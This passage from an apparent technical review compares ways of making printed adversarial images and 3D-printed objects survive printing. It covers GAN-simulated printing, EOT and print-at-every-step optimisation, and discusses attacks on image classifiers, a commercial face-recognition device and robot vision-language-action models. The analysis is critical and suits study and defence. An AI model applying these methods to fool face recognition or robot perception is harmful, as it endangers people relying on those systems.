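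One version used pix2pix, which compares simulated and real photographs pixel by pixel and so needs closely aligned pairs. The other used CycleGAN, which works without pairs. CycleGAN also trains a network to turn photographs back into files, and penalises any difference between the recovered file and the original.

The network predicts how printing changes the clean image but not how it will change the perturbation, which is a narrower role than its description suggests. The software first uses the network to convert the clean image into a simulated photograph. It then computes a perturbation with EOT and adds it to the simulated photograph, which the attacker prints.

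Jan and colleagues justify this with a test in which they repeatedly printed and photographed 30 images. They report that the first round did the most damage, so an image that has already gone through a simulated round should lose less in the real one. Their measurements only partly support this. Structural similarity to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42 over four rounds, with most of the loss in the first. But mean squared error rose nearly as much in the second and third rounds (by 1,392 and 1,445) as in the first (1,789), and by only 228 in the fourth. Neither metric measures how well a small perturbation added to the image survives.

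The attack worked well on paper. The researchers tested 102 images, each time targeting the class to which Inception-v3 assigned the lowest probability. Every method in the table below succeeded on all the images in digital form. The table shows how well each worked in photographs taken from directly in front.

| How the researchers made the image | Read as the chosen wrong class |
|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack on the original file | 0% |
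| Attack optimised over photographs of the clean print | 55% |
| EOT on the original file | 78% |
| EOT on a CycleGAN simulation | 85% |
| EOT on a pix2pix simulation | 91% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the clean print | 84% |

The last three rows cast doubt on whether the method works mainly by predicting the print accurately. If it did, a real photograph should have been the best starting point, but it did slightly worse than pix2pix. CycleGAN's simulations were closer to real photographs than pix2pix's, yet its attacks were weaker. Jan and colleagues suggest that pix2pix removes some features of the original object, which makes the image easier to attack. Starting from an ordinary blurred or faded copy would have been a useful control.

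The pix2pix simulations weren't very accurate, either. With 200 training pairs, their average structural similarity to the real photographs was 0.45, and 300 pairs raised it only to 0.46. In the repeated-printing test, the unprocessed files had a similarity of 0.69 to photographs of their prints. The two figures may come from different images and have different alignment errors, but it's possible that the network's output was less like the photograph than the original file was.

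The comparison also favours the network in two ways. The EOT baseline included changes in size, angle and position, but not the random colour errors that Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D prints. The perturbation limit of 30 levels out of 255 applied only to what EOT added, not to the additional changes the network made to the image.

The network had learned only from front views, but its attacks still succeeded 62% of the time at a 45-degree angle, compared with 33% for EOT alone.

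### Printing at every step

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples* uses real prints instead of simulating the printer. At each step, the researchers printed the current images, photographed the sheet, cropped the images out and gave them to ResNet-50. They calculated the model's loss from these photographs, so it reflected every colour error, blur and camera effect that occurred.

The difficulty is working out how to change the file. Software can calculate how the loss would respond to each pixel of the photograph, but it can't pass a gradient back through a camera and a sheet of paper. The researchers used a straight-through estimator, which assumes that a change in a file pixel produces an equal change in the same pixel of the photograph. They write the photograph as

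d(x + δ) = x + δ + C

where d stands for printing, photographing and cropping, δ is the perturbation and C is the measured difference between the photograph and the file. The software treats C as a constant when calculating the gradient. For example, if a file value of 0.70 produces a photographed value of 0.55, C is −0.15. The software evaluates the loss at 0.55, then applies the resulting correction to 0.70.

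The assumption doesn't have to be exact because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. If brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, even by half as much, the step goes in the right direction. This should usually hold for prints on paper, except for colours at the edge of the printer's gamut, where changing the file may have no effect.

Blur can give the straight-through estimator's gradient the wrong sign. Suppose each photographed pixel takes 40% of its value from the matching pixel in the file and 30% from each of that pixel's two neighbours. Suppose also that brightening the middle photographed pixel by one unit would raise the loss by 1, while brightening either neighbour would lower it by 2. The straight-through estimator ignores the blur, so the attack would brighten the middle pixel in the file to raise the loss. But this would also brighten the neighbours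 in the photograph, and the loss would change by 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.8. Such errors should be more common in translucent resin than on laser-printed paper, particularly for fine patterns.

ResNet-50 recognised five of the six unmodified images the researchers tested, both as digital files and in photographs of the prints. The table shows how many it recognised after a 12-step attack.

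| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary attack, photographed | Printed at every step, photographed | Printed at every step, digital file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 levels | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 levels | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 16 levels | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Reaching zero with a change of only 4 levels is impressive, since most of Kurakin and colleagues' subtle attacks failed at 16. However, six images is a very small sample. The researchers photographed each of the 113 sheets only once, so each result in the table comes from one photograph of one sheet. A second photograph, or a second copy of the final sheet, would have shown how stable the result was.

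The researchers blamed the remaining gap between their attack and a purely digital one on imperfect cropping and the narrower range of pixel values mentioned earlier. The cropping sometimes left white edges around an image, and any misalignment makes the software correct the wrong pixels.

The gradient can be calculated with a better approximation than equal pixel values. The same researchers placed patches in 20 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA to disrupt the detector Faster R-CNN. They calculated the loss from the simulator's full images but passed the gradient through a much simpler program that only adjusted the patch for perspective. With changes of up to 8 levels, the detector's average precision fell from 43.3% to 4.2%. An ordinary attack reduced it only to 38.7%, even with no limit on the changes. The experiment involved no printing, and the researchers left 3D textures and combining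 their method with EOT to future work. Still, the result suggests that a rough model of a distortion can be good enough for the gradient when the loss comes from accurate images. For resin, that model might be a measured blur or the scattering network from Rittig and colleagues.

### Changing the printer or the material

Of the three methods that use real prints, only the image-to-image network was tested directly on a second printer. Jan and colleagues made their attacks for a Canon inkjet and then printed them on a Xerox laser printer with a higher resolution. The success rate rose from 91% to 97%. Attacks made with EOT alone improved more, from 78% to 91%, so the network's lead shrank from 13 percentage points to 6. The better printer evidently removed some of the losses the network was meant to compensate for. The researchers did not try a worse printer, which would have been a harder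 test.

Changing the phone made little difference to the network's attacks, which still succeeded 90% of the time, while those made with EOT alone fell to 68%. Changing the classifier lowered the network's success rate far more, to 54% on Xception (2017), 37% on MobileNet (2017) and 35% on ResNet (2015). Jan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to image size, since Xception uses the same input size as Inception-v3 and the other two resize the image.

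Attacks that were printed at every step of the optimisation could fail on a better printer, because the perturbation had adapted to the laser printer's errors. A perfect printer would reproduce the digital files in the last column of the table. ResNet-50 recognised three of the six at 4 levels and above, so removing the printer's errors could undo half of those attacks.

Xu and colleagues printed all their patterns on white T-shirts of the same style and did not test the map on another fabric or printer. A new material would need a new chart, because the map describes one combination of ink, fabric, camera and light.

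The methods also differ in how many prints they need when starting again. A colour map needs only one printed chart. An image-to-image network trained like the one from Jan and colleagues would need about 200 prints. Printing at every step of a 12-step attack takes 13 prints, including the starting version, and has to be repeated for each new texture. If an object takes 10 hours to print, the 13 prints take 130 hours, before any cleaning or finishing. Photographing each object from several angles would add work but no extra prints.

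Print-to-print variation is another problem for the last method on a 3D printer. If the colours shift between steps, C changes too, and the software can't separate the texture's effect on the loss from the printer's. The effects of small steps would be particularly hard to judge.

### 3D-printed face pieces

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) shows that current colour printing can produce wearable adversarial objects, but it does not measure printing loss. The researchers printed pieces in resin on a Stratasys J850 Prime and tested 50 pairs of people, each made up of a wearer and the person the system was supposed to mistake the wearer for. One unnamed commercial device accepted 33 of the 50 pairs on face recognition alone, and 23 when they also had to pass its check for fake faces.

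These figures don't measure how well the adversarial colours survived printing. The optimisation changed the shape of each piece as well as its texture, and a printer might reproduce the shape accurately while getting the colours wrong. The supplement names the printer and lists results for every pair, but it gives no colour errors. Separating the two effects would require pieces with the same shape and an unmodified texture. The fall from 33 to 23 comes from a second test in the device, so it isn't a printing loss.

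### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these print tests date from 2015 to 2017. *Tex3D* (2026) tests adversarial textures against four newer models that control robots: OpenVLA and π0 (both 2024), and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 (both 2025). Its simulated tests use LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that involve recognising objects, understanding where they are and carrying out longer sequences of actions.

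For its physical experiments, the team 3D-printed ordinary objects for a robot to pick up and place, along with adversarial versions of them. The ordinary objects could serve as clean prints to compare with their adversarial versions.

However, success rates from these tests can't be compared directly with the turtle's 82% to judge how well a texture survived printing. The turtle's figure is a share of separate photographs, while a robot processes many images during one task and its movements change what the camera records next. A texture that fails in most images could still ruin the task by misleading the robot at a critical moment, and a robot misled early on might recover.
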